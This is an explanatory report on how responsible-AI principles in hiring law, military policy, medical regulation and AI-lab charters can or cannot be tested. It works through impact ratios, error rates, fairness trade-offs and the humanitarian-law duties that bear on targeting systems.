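# Responsible-AI principles in weapons, medicine and frontier AI: what they specify and what can be tested

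## What do responsible-AI principles say, and what makes one testable?

Responsible-AI principles are short lists of general duties for artificial intelligence systems, typically fairness, transparency, accountability, safety, privacy and human oversight. Governments, companies and international bodies wrote most of the early ones in the second half of the 2010s, mainly for commercial and public-service software such as programs that rank job applicants, score borrowers or sort benefit claims. Armed forces, health bodies and the laboratories that develop the most capable AI models have since adopted their own versions.

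Almost anyone can agree with such a list, but checking whether a particular system follows it is much harder, even for hiring software, one of the most ordinary applications these lists cover.

### Where the lists came from

Microsoft published six principles in 2018 (fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, accountability), and Google published its own list that June. In April 2019 a group of experts appointed by the European Commission issued its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues, 2026) lists the guidelines' seven requirements in order: human agency and oversight; technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance; transparency; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; societal and environmental well-being; and accountability.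 A month after the guidelines came out, the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted similar principles, and the G20 governments soon borrowed from them.

Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena compared 84 documents in a 2019 survey, *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines*, and sorted their contents into eleven clusters. *Ethics Testing* (Tan, Wang and Li, 2026) lists these as transparency, justice and fairness, non-maleficence (doing no harm), responsibility, privacy, beneficence, freedom and autonomy, trust, sustainability, dignity, and solidarity. The first five each appeared in more than half of the documents, but no cluster appeared in all 84. In 2020, Jessica Fjeld and colleagues at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center found eight themes in 36 prominent documents. Fairness appeared in every document, and human control of technology in roughly two thirds. A later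 review that Tan and colleagues use lists 17 principles, so the number evidently depends on how finely researchers divide them.

The counts also overstate the agreement. Jobin and colleagues found that the documents differed on what the shared principles meant, whom they applied to and how to put them into practice. The European group's fairness requirement shows how hard a principle can be to apply. In Irigoyen and colleagues' summary, systems must avoid biases that could marginalise or unfairly disadvantage people. An engineer reading this would know what to worry about, but not how to tell a biased hiring tool from an unbiased one.

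### Five parts of a testable principle

Before anyone can fail a principle, five things have to be in place:

1. **A named object.** Which system, in which version, for which use?
2. **A measured quantity.** Something two competent people could work out from the same data and agree on.
3. **A failure threshold.** A value, fixed beforehand, at which the system has failed.
4. **A procedure run by someone with access.** A person other than the builder who can get at the system or its records, and a method for that person to follow.
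5. **A consequence.** Something that happens after a failure, such as a fine, a repair or a withdrawal from use.

This five-part test is the report's own, and no statute or technical standard states it in this form. It is useful for comparing duties that come from very different sources. A requirement can have all five parts and still be a bad one, because it can specify careful measurement of the wrong thing.

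A numerical score does not by itself make a principle testable. The British government's *Data Ethics Framework* of 2020 has three overarching principles: transparency, accountability and fairness. Tan and colleagues note that it calls for a score from 0 to 5 on each, with 5 meaning full compliance. But if a project team gives itself a 4 for fairness, an outsider cannot show that the score should have been a 2 unless it is based on a defined quantity.

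### Two error rates that are easy to confuse

Software that flags things is usually measured by an error rate, and the choice of rate matters a lot. In an invented example, a program checks 1,000 job applications for forged certificates, and 20 of the applications contain one.

| | Forged (20) | Genuine (980) |
|---|---|---|
| **Program flags it** | 18 true positives | 49 false positives |
| **Program passes it** | 2 false negatives | 931 true negatives |

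The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless cases that the program wrongly flags, here 49 of 980, or 5%. The *positive predictive value* is the share of flagged cases that the program flags correctly, here 18 of 67, or about 27%. A vendor could therefore truthfully advertise a 5% false positive rate even though nearly three in four flagged applicants had done nothing wrong. This happens because genuine applications outnumber forged ones by 49 to 1, so even 5% of them is more than all the forgeries. If 200 of the 1,000 applications contained forgeries, the same program, with the same error rates, would catch 180 of them and wrongly flag 40 genuine ones, which would raise its positive predictive value to 82%.

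So a duty to be "accurate" leaves open which of these figures has to be good, and for what mix of cases.

### Fairness in hiring as a number

Calculating either rate requires knowing the truth about each case. Employers rarely know it, since they never see how the applicants they rejected would have done in the job. US regulators settled on a cruder measure that requires only head counts.

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) quote the federal guideline known as the four-fifths rule, under which enforcement agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that the procedure disadvantages one group more than another. If a tool selects 30 of 100 applicants from one group and 50 of 100 from another, the ratio of the selection rates is 0.30 ÷ 0.50 = 0.6, well below the threshold of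 0.8. The tool would have to select 40 people from the first group to reach that threshold.

In practice, a ratio of 0.6 is a reason to investigate further, but it does not prove discrimination. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency for workplace civil rights, has called the guideline "merely a rule of thumb". Other measures of fairness compare error rates between groups and can conflict with this ratio. Still, an investigator can use the guideline to show that a particular tool fell below the threshold.

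### What New York City's law supplied

Unlike the guideline, the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) requires employers to make calculations public. It took effect in July 2023, and *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the first law anywhere to mandate bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems. An employer may screen candidates with an "automated employment decision tool" only if an independent auditor has examined the tool within the past year and the employer has posted a summary of the results. The auditor must have had no part in developing, distributing or using the tool, and no financial interest in the employer or the vendor. Candidates who live in the city must get at least ten business days' notice.

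Under the city's implementing rule, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate and reports the resulting "impact ratio" by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. In the rule's worked example of 2,571 applicants, the ratios for men and women are 1.00 and 0.979. The tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, giving them an impact ratio of 0.789, just under four-fifths. One more selection would have raised it to about 0.90. Because one selection can change a small group's ratio this much, the rule lets auditors leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. Native American women make up 0.7% of the example, so an auditor could leave them out.

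Some tools give each candidate a score and leave the cut-off to the employer. For these tools, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, objected that this misses differences elsewhere in the range of scores. For example, if half of each group scores above the median, the impact ratio is a perfect 1.0, even if the employer interviews only the top twenty candidates and all of them belong to one group.

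The rule also leaves many choices to the auditor. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) lists three of these choices: how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret that evidence. The rule does not specify whether the audit covers only the tool or the whole hiring decision around it.

The largest omission in Local Law 144 is a threshold, so no impact ratio, however low, breaks the law. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces it, says in its published guidance that the law requires no specific action in response to an audit's results, though other anti-discrimination laws still apply. The fines are for failing to audit, publish or notify. They run up to $500 for a first violation and from $500 to $1,500 for later ones, with each day of unlawful use counted separately. Of the five parts, the law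 supplies a quantity and an outside examiner. Its consequence applies to those procedural failures rather than to the audit's results, and a reader who wants a threshold has to take one from the federal guideline.

Even the object named in the law is loosely defined. A tool falls under the law only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore run identical software and only one would need an audit, depending on how each describes its own process.

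### What people found when they checked

In late 2023 Wright and colleagues sent 155 students to look for audits and notices on the websites of 391 employers, searching as a job applicant might, for up to half an hour per employer. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The researchers did not conclude that employers were widely breaking the law, because an employer with no audit on display might use no such tool, might have decided that its tool was out of scope, or might be hiding a bad result, and an outsider cannot tell which. They called this situation "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their follow-up questions, 23 replied that the law did not apply to them.

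Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios fell below 0.8, but there is good reason to doubt that they are representative. In a companion study, auditors told interviewers that many tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum fine for non-compliance at $547,500 a year, and a discrimination suit can cost much more. A cautious lawyer might well advise a client with a poor ratio to withhold the audit and risk the fine.

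Gerchick and colleagues later gathered all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024, and 53% of them contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. The earlier count was of single ratios, and one audit can report a dozen or more, so the two results are compatible. The quality of the audits is more troubling. In 83% of them, race or sex was missing for some applicants, and in several it was missing for most applicants. More than half of the audits reported an impact ratio above 1, which is impossible under the rule's definition. The rule permits test data when an employer has too little real data, and some auditors had generated theirs with a random-number function.

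Missing data can overturn a result. Gerchick and colleagues calculated the possible effect by supposing that all the unidentified applicants belonged to a single group. If the tool selected *s* of that group's *n* known members, and *x* applicants are unidentified, the group's true selection rate lies between *s*/(*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*)/(*n* + *x*). For example, if a tool selects 40 of 100 known members of one group and 50% of the most selected group, the ratio is 0.8. With 25 unidentified applicants, the first group's rate could be anywhere from 32% to 52%, and the ratio anywhere from 0.64 to 1.04. On this assumption, 70% of the published ratios could really lie below 0.8. The researchers acknowledge that the assumption is extreme. When they instead spread the unidentified applicants across groups in the same proportions as the known ones, that share fell to 28%.

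Enforcement was weak too. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, reported on the city's first two years and judged its system "ineffective". According to DLA Piper (2026), in *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's 311 helpline about hiring tools never reached the department. The auditors also found at least 17 potential problems in the postings of 32 companies, where the department had found one problem. Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) adds that the department made little use of the city's own technology office, despite admitting that it lacked the expertise itself. Six months before the report, its then commissioner described the bias audit as a "novel and, at the time, undefined concept" that the city had given to an agency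 with no expertise in AI or discrimination and no new money (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*).

The department has since agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, and it has a new commissioner and a larger budget. In *Don't Try This in New York City* (November 2026), the law firm WilmerHale told clients to expect more aggressive enforcement and to take stock of their automated hiring tools.

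Since January 2026, Illinois has treated the use of AI that has a discriminatory effect in employment decisions as a civil rights violation, but it does not require an annual audit to detect that effect. Connecticut's new law, due to apply from October 2027, is modelled on New York's but requires disclosure instead of a bias audit. Washington Legal Foundation notes that Connecticut courts may still consider an employer's anti-bias testing as evidence.

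### Can principles do the work alone?

In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019), the ethicist Brent Mittelstadt gave a general account of this gap. Many lists of AI principles resemble the four principles of medical ethics: respect for autonomy, beneficence, non-maleficence and justice. Mittelstadt objected that medicine has never relied on those four alone. Doctors share the aim of promoting the patient's health and owe the patient a duty of loyalty. They also inherit a long professional tradition about what good conduct is and tried methods for applying it to cases, and those who fall short can be sued or lose their licence. AI developers had no close equivalent of any of this. Their first obligations are usually to an employer, and no professional body can bar them from practising. Mittelstadt concluded that it was too early to celebrate agreement on principles, because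 it could hide deep political and moral disagreement about what they required.

Defenders of the lists can accept nearly all of this. They reply that a broad principle exists to guide the people who will later write narrower rules, so it should not be faulted for leaving the details to them. Their best evidence comes from Europe. Irigoyen and colleagues trace the EU's AI Act back to the expert group's seven requirements. The Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, include risk management, data governance, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy, as well as a conformity assessment before the system reaches the market. Canada's federal government went into more detail. Its agencies must answer 51 questions about risk and 34 about mitigation before they automate a decision about people, and the systems that score highest need outside peer review.

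The reply seems right about what principles are for, and New York's law is a fair example of a principle guiding a rule. But the practical objection still holds, because until someone writes the narrower rule, an organisation can endorse fairness without any risk of failing at it. Elizabeth Seger conceded more in a 2022 defence of the lists. Seger thought the complaints about translating principles into practice largely undermined the idea of principles as a starting point for rules, and that the main value of principles was their slow influence on the culture of the people who build AI. An auditor would find that influence very hard to measure.

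## What changed when armed forces, medicine and AI labs adopted the lists?

Armed forces, health bodies and AI laboratories kept most of the civilian vocabulary but made larger changes to what each word requires and who benefits from it. New York's hiring law, for instance, requires employers to tell job applicants about a tool that screens them. The Pentagon's nearest equivalent requires the department to make sure its own staff understand the systems they use.

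### The Pentagon's five words

In 2018 the US Department of Defense asked an outside advisory committee, the Defense Innovation Board, to propose ethical principles for military AI. The board spent 15 months consulting more than 100 experts and published a draft in 2019, the Defense Innovation Board's *AI Principles*. The department adopted an edited version in February 2020, which it announced in the U.S. Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*. The five principles apply to combat and office software alike:

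- **Responsible.** Personnel exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and remain responsible for developing, deploying and using AI.
- **Equitable.** The department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias.
- **Traceable.** Relevant personnel understand the technology, its development and its operation, and the methods, data sources and documentation are open to audit.
- **Reliable.** Each system has explicit, well-defined uses, and the department tests its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses for as long as it is in service.
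- **Governable.** Systems do what their designers intended, can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and come with a way to disengage or deactivate them if they misbehave.

The Defense Innovation Board deliberately avoided the word "fairness". Its *DIB AI Principles supporting document* cites a departmental mantra that fights should not be fair, and argues that an unfair advantage over an adversary makes war less likely. The board also wanted targeting systems to have some bias, favouring enemy combatants as targets and steering away from civilians. It expected the principle to matter more outside combat, for example in software that helps choose whom to promote, so the principle would mainly protect the department's own people.

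The department made small edits to the board's draft, two of which weakened it. The board had wanted people to remain responsible for the *outcomes* of AI systems, but the adopted text omits outcomes. The department also changed a commitment to "avoid" bias into one to "minimize" it. A third edit strengthened the draft, which had required only technical experts to understand a system. The final text covers all "relevant personnel", which could include a commander with no engineering training.

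The draft of "governable" also singled out systems that show unintended *escalatory* behaviour. The board feared that opposing AI systems might react to each other faster than leaders could find a way to back down, and it pointed to the circuit breakers that halt stock-market trading when prices hit a set limit. The adopted wording covers any unintended behaviour, including escalation, but a tester would have no particular reason to look for escalation.

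The department did not make privacy a principle. The board had discussed it under "equitable", mostly as something the department owes its own personnel. In 2021 the U.S. deputy secretary of defense reaffirmed the same five principles in *Implementing Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Department of Defense*. The following year, Emelia Probasco of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, pointed out that privacy was still missing and argued that a liberal democracy should want it included.

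### What Britain and the alliances added

The UK Ministry of Defence published its five principles in June 2022, in an annex to *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*. They are human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. The British text, unlike the American one, keeps accountability for outcomes, but it has no separate principle on switching systems off.

Human-centricity is the British addition. Liivoja (2025), in *Principles of Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence and Applicable International Law*, traces the term to civilian debates, including a 2019 Japanese government statement that used it to cover everything from human rights to technological divides. The British version is narrower, and requires the ministry to assess a system's good and bad effects on people throughout the system's life. Liivoja cites the directive that puts the principles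 into practice, the UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 Part 1* (November 2024), which requires project teams to identify everyone a system affects, including the targets of military action, and to justify any harm by greater benefits. An online guide, *The UK's AI Principles*, includes adversaries among the people whose treatment should rest on fairness and respect. It is hard to see how a project team would score a system's effects on people it helps to kill.

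NATO adopted six principles in 2021 and kept them when it revised its AI strategy in 2024: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Lawfulness, the new one, commits members to national and international law, including the laws of war and, "as applicable", human rights law. The American and British lists leave it out, but both governments already accept that military AI must be lawful, so the principle adds no new obligation. Liivoja reads it as a reminder that obeying the law is necessary for responsible use but not sufficient.

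Roughly 60 states have endorsed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States sponsored in November 2023. It sets out "measures" rather than "principles", but much of the content is familiar: well-defined uses, less unintended bias, auditable methods, and safeguards that include deactivation. Its preamble states that military AI should operate within a responsible human chain of command and control. Like the other military lists, the declaration is not legally binding.

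### Which military principles recur

*Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Goussac and Boulanin, 2026), written for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), compares nine documents from 2019 to 2025. Four are national documents from France, the United States, Britain and Japan. The others are from the European Parliament, NATO, the sponsors of the 2023 declaration and two international summits.

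| Principle | Documents that include it (of 9) |
|---|---|
| Reliability, safety and security | 8 |
| Traceability, explainability and understanding | 8 |
| Responsibility and accountability | 7 |
| Effects on humans, equitability and bias mitigation | 6 |
| Lawfulness | 5 |
| Governability | 4 |
| Human role | 3 |

A human role and a way to stop the system, which most people would want first from a military list, are at the bottom of the table in large part because of how the principles were sorted. Goussac and Boulanin treat human control over the use of force as part of responsibility, and they discuss disengaging a system under reliability, not governability. The Pentagon's phrase about human judgment, for instance, appears under "responsible". The count of three therefore means that few documents give the human role its own heading. Goussac and Boulanin also write that *every* framework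 emphasises human responsibility, although their table leaves two documents blank in that row. The ranking shows fairly well which headings governments choose, but it is a poor measure of how much each government cares about a subject.

The top of the table is easier to interpret. Commanders want any equipment to be reliable and understood, regardless of ethics, and a government gives up little by endorsing these principles.

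### Medicine's two lists

The World Health Organization set out six principles in its 2021 guidance *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health*:

- protecting human autonomy
- promoting human well-being, safety and the public interest
- ensuring transparency, explainability and intelligibility
- fostering responsibility and accountability
- ensuring inclusiveness and equity
- promoting AI that is responsive and sustainable

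The medical list is close to the civilian lists, and it mentions patients directly. Its autonomy principle includes consent and privacy. Its accountability principle includes a way for people to question a decision based on an algorithm and to obtain redress if it harms them. The last principle also covers energy use and health workers whose jobs AI may change, which the Pentagon's five principles do not address.

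Device makers have a second and much more technical list. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, published its ten principles of good machine learning practice in January 2025, building on a 2021 version by American, Canadian and British regulators. The first four require a well-understood intended use and expertise from several disciplines; sound software engineering and security; clinical data that represent the intended patients; and test data independent of the training data. The next three concern suitable reference standards, a model suited to its data and purpose, and how well the human and the AI perform as a team. The last three cover testing under clinically relevant conditions, clear information for users, and monitoring after release.

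No principle on this second list is called "fairness" or "accountability". Fairness appears mainly as a requirement for representative data, which an outsider could check by comparing the ages, sexes and ethnic groups in a data set with those of the patients who will use the device. This requirement is more precise than the WHO's "equity" but narrower. A device that worked equally well for everyone but was available only in rich hospitals would fail the WHO's principle but not the regulators'.

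### What the laboratories kept

The February 2025 version of Google's principles has three headings: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. The older duties now appear under the second heading, where Google commits to appropriate human oversight, widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, avoidance of unfair bias, and privacy and security. Google also commits, under the first heading, to developing AI where the likely overall benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks. This could serve as a threshold if Google specified how to measure the benefits and risks.

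OpenAI's 2018 charter departed further from the civilian model. Its four headings were broadly distributed benefits, long-term safety, technical leadership and cooperative orientation, with none for fairness, transparency or privacy. The company included technical leadership, which civilian lists do not require, because it argued that it had to be at the front of the field to influence the outcome.

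The charter did make one unusually specific promise. If another safety-conscious project with compatible values came close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. A typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The promise specifies an action and a rough threshold, but not who would estimate the chance. Presumably OpenAI would, although it would have the most to lose. Both developers have since put most of their checkable commitments into frontier safety frameworks, separate policies that link dangerous capabilities to tests and safeguards.

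Set side by side, the general lists treat the six usual duties as follows.

| Civilian duty | Pentagon, 2020 | UK, 2022 | WHO, 2021 | Google, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Less unintended bias | Less bias and other unintended harm | Inclusiveness and equity, including access | Avoiding unfair bias |
| Transparency | Understanding by relevant personnel; auditable methods | Understanding by relevant individuals | Public or documented information before use | No separate duty |
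| Accountability | Personnel remain responsible | Human responsibility, including for outcomes | Responsibility, with redress for those harmed | Due diligence and feedback mechanisms |
| Safety | Testing within defined uses; deactivation | Reliability | Safety, accuracy and efficacy for defined uses | Testing, monitoring and safeguards |
| Privacy | No separate principle | No separate principle | Part of autonomy | Promoted alongside security |
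| Human oversight | Appropriate judgment and care | Defined means of human control | Humans in control of medical decisions | Appropriate human oversight |

### One clause from each field

The table below uses the five-part test to show how much of this wording someone could check. It covers one clause from the Pentagon's "governable" principle, one from the device regulators and one from Google, all among the more concrete lines in their lists.

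| | Pentagon: "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior" | Device regulators: training datasets are independent of test datasets | Google: "rigorous design, testing, monitoring, and safeguards to mitigate unintended or harmful outcomes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Named object** | Partly: any deployed system | Yes: the data behind a particular device | Open |
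| **Measured quantity** | Partly: whether the system stops | Yes: overlap between the two sets | Open |
| **Failure threshold** | Open | Partly: the sets should not depend on each other | Open |
| **Procedure run by someone with access** | Open | Open | Open |
| **Consequence** | Open | Open | Open |

The medical clause works best because it describes a specific mistake. Suppose every patient has three scans, and a developer randomly assigns each scan to the training set with a probability of 80% and to the test set otherwise. The chance that all three of a patient's scans land in the same set is 0.8³ + 0.2³ = 0.52, so about 48% of patients will appear in both sets. The software can then score well by recognising patients it has already seen instead of recognising disease. An examiner with the patient identifiers could find this in minutes, and the developer could fix it by assigning whole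 patients to one set or the other. The sets can also be dependent in subtler ways, such as when both come from a single hospital's scanner, so the regulators leave some room for judgement.

The Pentagon's clause is an engineering requirement, and a tester could send a stop command a hundred times and count how often the system stopped. But the clause doesn't specify whether 95 successes would be enough, how many seconds the system may take, or whether the command must get through when an enemy is jamming the radio link. Someone also has to decide that the system's behaviour is unintended before sending the command.

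Google's clause would be very difficult to fail. Any developer that tests its models at all can describe its testing as rigorous.

None of the three clauses specifies who checks compliance or what happens when a system fails to comply. In medicine, device law covers both, and a regulator can keep a product off the market, so a principle there does not need its own means of enforcement. Military buyers can also reject equipment, but that does not show that they have done so because of these principles.

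### Should everyone use the same words?

Armed forces have reason to use a common vocabulary because they buy much of their AI from companies that also have civilian customers, and because they fight alongside allies. The Defense Innovation Board chose "traceable" partly to match the OECD's principles. The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026) takes its definition of an AI system from the OECD. Netta Goussac suggested in an earlier essay for SIPRI that militaries without their own purchasing guidance could learn from civilian standards, such as those of the engineers' association IEEE.

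The argument about allies is mostly practical. Stanley-Lockman (2021), in *Responsible and Ethical Military AI*, warned that if coalition partners build their systems on different legal and ethical assumptions, their forces may be unable to communicate or operate together, and one country might think another was not sharing the risk equally. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Enabling the responsible use of AI in defence* (2022) lists harmony with allies as an aim of the British principles, and NATO describes its six principles as a "common baseline" for trustworthiness and interoperability.

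Probasco made the most detailed proposal for sharing terms with industry. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was then drafting a framework for managing AI risks that defined twelve characteristics of trustworthy AI. Probasco recommended that the Pentagon adopt or adapt most of these and keep only "responsible" and "traceable" as its own. Engineers, contract managers and operators would then use the terms in the same way.

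Yet Probasco's examples also show what can go wrong when people define the same word differently. NIST defines "reliability" as the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time under given conditions. The Pentagon's "reliable" covers safety, security and effectiveness, which engineers test in different ways. Probasco imagined software that correctly recognises 99.99% of mobile missile carriers when new but only 98% later on. Out of 10,000 carriers, it would go from missing one to missing 200, a decline that matters under NIST's definition because it specifies a period of time. But both figures cover only real missile carriers, so they don't measure how often the software mistakes a bus for one, a false positive that could kill the passengers.

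"Transparent" and "traceable" are also easy to confuse. NIST's transparency concerns what people can find out about an AI system they are dealing with, including whether it is an AI system. Probasco considers the Pentagon's "traceable" a higher bar, because personnel must understand a system's development and operation as well as the technology. The bar is higher for personnel, but the principle gives nobody outside the department a right to learn anything.

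"Responsibility" may be the worst case. Liivoja found that the military texts use the word in two senses, and none of the texts defines it. One sense is the human involvement needed while a system operates, and the other is that somebody answers for the consequences. A weapon could select and attack targets without human involvement while a named officer remained accountable, which would satisfy only the second sense. An operator could also approve every strike and never have to answer for any of them. Two allies could both endorse "responsibility" with these opposite arrangements in mind and discover the difference during an operation.

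The case for shared terms is therefore strongest when they come with definitions, as Probasco intended. It is weakest for human involvement, where Liivoja doubts that anyone can write a more precise rule to cover every AI system. Goussac and Boulanin would instead put precise requirements in purchasing documents. They recommend that governments publish what they expect of suppliers, including acceptable error rates, confidence thresholds and testing protocols. A contract can name the exact system and its use, give the buyer the right to test it, and let the buyer refuse delivery if it fails.

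## What can fairness require of a weapon or a frontier model?

To put a fairness requirement in a purchasing contract, the buyer has to set an acceptable error rate and decide which error rates should match between which groups of people. Statisticians have proved that some of the obvious choices about which rates should match are incompatible.

### Four meanings of fairness

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a program that some American courts use to predict which defendants will commit another crime, was biased against Black defendants. Among people who did not go on to reoffend, it had rated Black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Northpointe, the company that developed the program, replied that a high-risk rating was correct about equally often for both races. Both had their figures right, but they were using different definitions of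 fairness. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, compared four:

- *Statistical parity*: the program flags the same share of each group. The four-fifths rule in hiring is a looser version.
- *Error rate balance*: each group has the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate, which is the share of real cases that the program misses. ProPublica was checking this.
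- *Predictive parity*: each group has the same positive predictive value. This was Northpointe's measure.
- *Calibration*: people with the same score are equally likely to be real cases, whichever group they belong to.

Statistical parity suits hiring better than war, because nobody would want a targeting tool to flag equal shares of the people in two towns if only one town had fighters in it. The other three definitions look reasonable, but a tool usually cannot satisfy all three at once.

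Suppose a share *p* of a group are real cases (statisticians call this the base rate). The tool correctly flags *p*(1 − FNR) of the group, where FNR is the false negative rate, and wrongly flags (1 − *p*)FPR, where FPR is the false positive rate. The ratio of wrong flags to correct ones also equals (1 − PPV)/PPV, where PPV is the positive predictive value. Putting the two together and rearranging gives Chouldechova's equation:

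FPR = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

A group's false positive rate depends only on its base rate, positive predictive value and false negative rate, so if two groups match on the last two but have different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. In the Florida data on COMPAS, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. If the other two measures were equal, those base rates would make the false positive rate for Black defendants about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. COMPAS also missed a smaller share of Black reoffenders than white reoffenders, which pushed the actual ratio closer to two.

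A tool that never flags anyone wrongly escapes the conflict, because both false positive rates are then zero. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for tools that produce scores. They considered three conditions: the scores are calibrated, real cases get the same average score in each group, and harmless cases do too. A tool can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. It can nearly meet all three only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The proof applies no matter who or what assigns the scores, so using human analysts instead would not remove the conflict.

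### Two districts and one classifier

Base rates can differ enormously in war because fighters gather in some places. In an invented example, an army has a classifier that finds 90% of combatants and wrongly flags 1% of civilians. The army runs it in two districts of 10,000 people each, a contested one with 100 combatants and a quiet one with 10.

| | Contested district | Quiet district |
|---|---|---|
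| **Combatants** | 100 | 10 |
| **Civilians** | 9,900 | 9,990 |
| **Combatants it flags** | 90 | 9 |
| **Civilians it flags** | 99 | about 100 |
| **Combatants as a share of everyone it flags** | about 48% | about 8% |

The classifier passes an equal-error-rate test, and a civilian in either district has the same 1% chance of being wrongly flagged. But in the quiet district it flags 11 civilians for every combatant. An analyst who learned in the contested district that about half of flagged people are combatants would greatly overestimate that share after moving to the quiet district.

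To raise the quiet district's predictive value to 48% while still finding nine combatants, the developers would have to cut the false positive rate there to about 0.1%, or ten civilians. They could also satisfy predictive parity by letting the contested district's value fall to 8%, but that would wrongly flag about 1,000 civilians there instead of 99, without helping anyone in either district.

Error rate balance has the same weakness. A classifier that flagged half the civilians in both districts would pass if it also found combatants at equal rates. All four measures that Chouldechova lists compare groups with each other, so a system can wrong every group equally and still count as fair.

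### What the law of armed conflict requires

Attackers have legal duties that do not depend on such comparisons. SIPRI's *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (August 2025) focuses on three of them. These duties appear in the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions and also bind every party to a conflict as customary law.

*Distinction* allows a force to direct attacks only at combatants, civilians taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objects. It may not attack people who have surrendered or whose wounds have put them out of action. *Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. *Precaution* requires constant care to spare civilians, including doing everything feasible to check that a target is military and calling off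 an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

These duties apply in full even if every group faces the same error rates. In the contested district, a flagged person is slightly more likely to be a civilian than a combatant, and the 1977 protocol requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. A flag alone would therefore not justify an attack in either district. SIPRI adds that the law requires human judgement about the circumstances, which a statistical output cannot replace. SIPRI leaves open how certain an attacker must be when relying on AI.

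Some bias tests serve these duties. SIPRI describes how bias can harm civilians when a system misidentifies them as a threat or fails to detect them. For distinction, a tester could measure the false positive rate separately for each group of civilians that the system might confuse with fighters, and the positive predictive value in the place where the army intends to use the system. For proportionality, the important figure is the share of civilians in each group that the system detects, because a commander who relies on an undercount will underestimate the expected harm.

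Suppose a system detects 95% of people without disabilities and 60% of people with them. SIPRI reports that the share of people with disabilities can rise from around 16% in peacetime to as much as 30% during a conflict. Among 1,000 civilians near a target, the number the system misses would rise from 106 to 155, even though the software had not changed. A single test before the war would not reveal this, so a force that takes constant care would need to repeat the test.

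The false negative part of error rate balance has little to do with protecting civilians. A system trained only on pictures of male fighters may miss female fighters, which would give it a higher false negative rate for women. Correcting that imbalance would mean attacking more women. SIPRI sets the case aside because it creates an operational problem but no humanitarian risk.

The legal rule closest to an ordinary fairness principle is the ban on "adverse distinction", or unfavourable treatment on grounds such as race, religion or sex. It clearly protects prisoners and others in a force's power, but lawyers disagree about whether it also covers the choice of targets. If it does, a system that regularly overlooked one minority might break the law for that reason alone. If it doesn't, the attacker could still breach the duty of precaution, because negligently failing to take reasonable steps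 may be enough, without any intent to discriminate.

### Why a targeting system misjudges people

The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR, 2024) traces bias to three sources: poor or unrepresentative data, models that introduce or exaggerate bias, and developers and operators who add their own bias or overlook existing bias.

*Does Military AI Have Gender?* (Chandler, 2021) considers what a system might learn from data on the war in Afghanistan, where soldiers judged who was an acceptable target partly by age and sex. The system would probably learn to pick out men of military age as targets, including civilians. Removing age and sex from the data might not fix this, because clothing or the presence of a weapon can stand in for them. An audit could also miss this bias, because if the records list every dead man as a combatant, a system that reproduces them will appear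 to make no mistakes. The same flaw in auditing has concealed racial bias in health algorithms.

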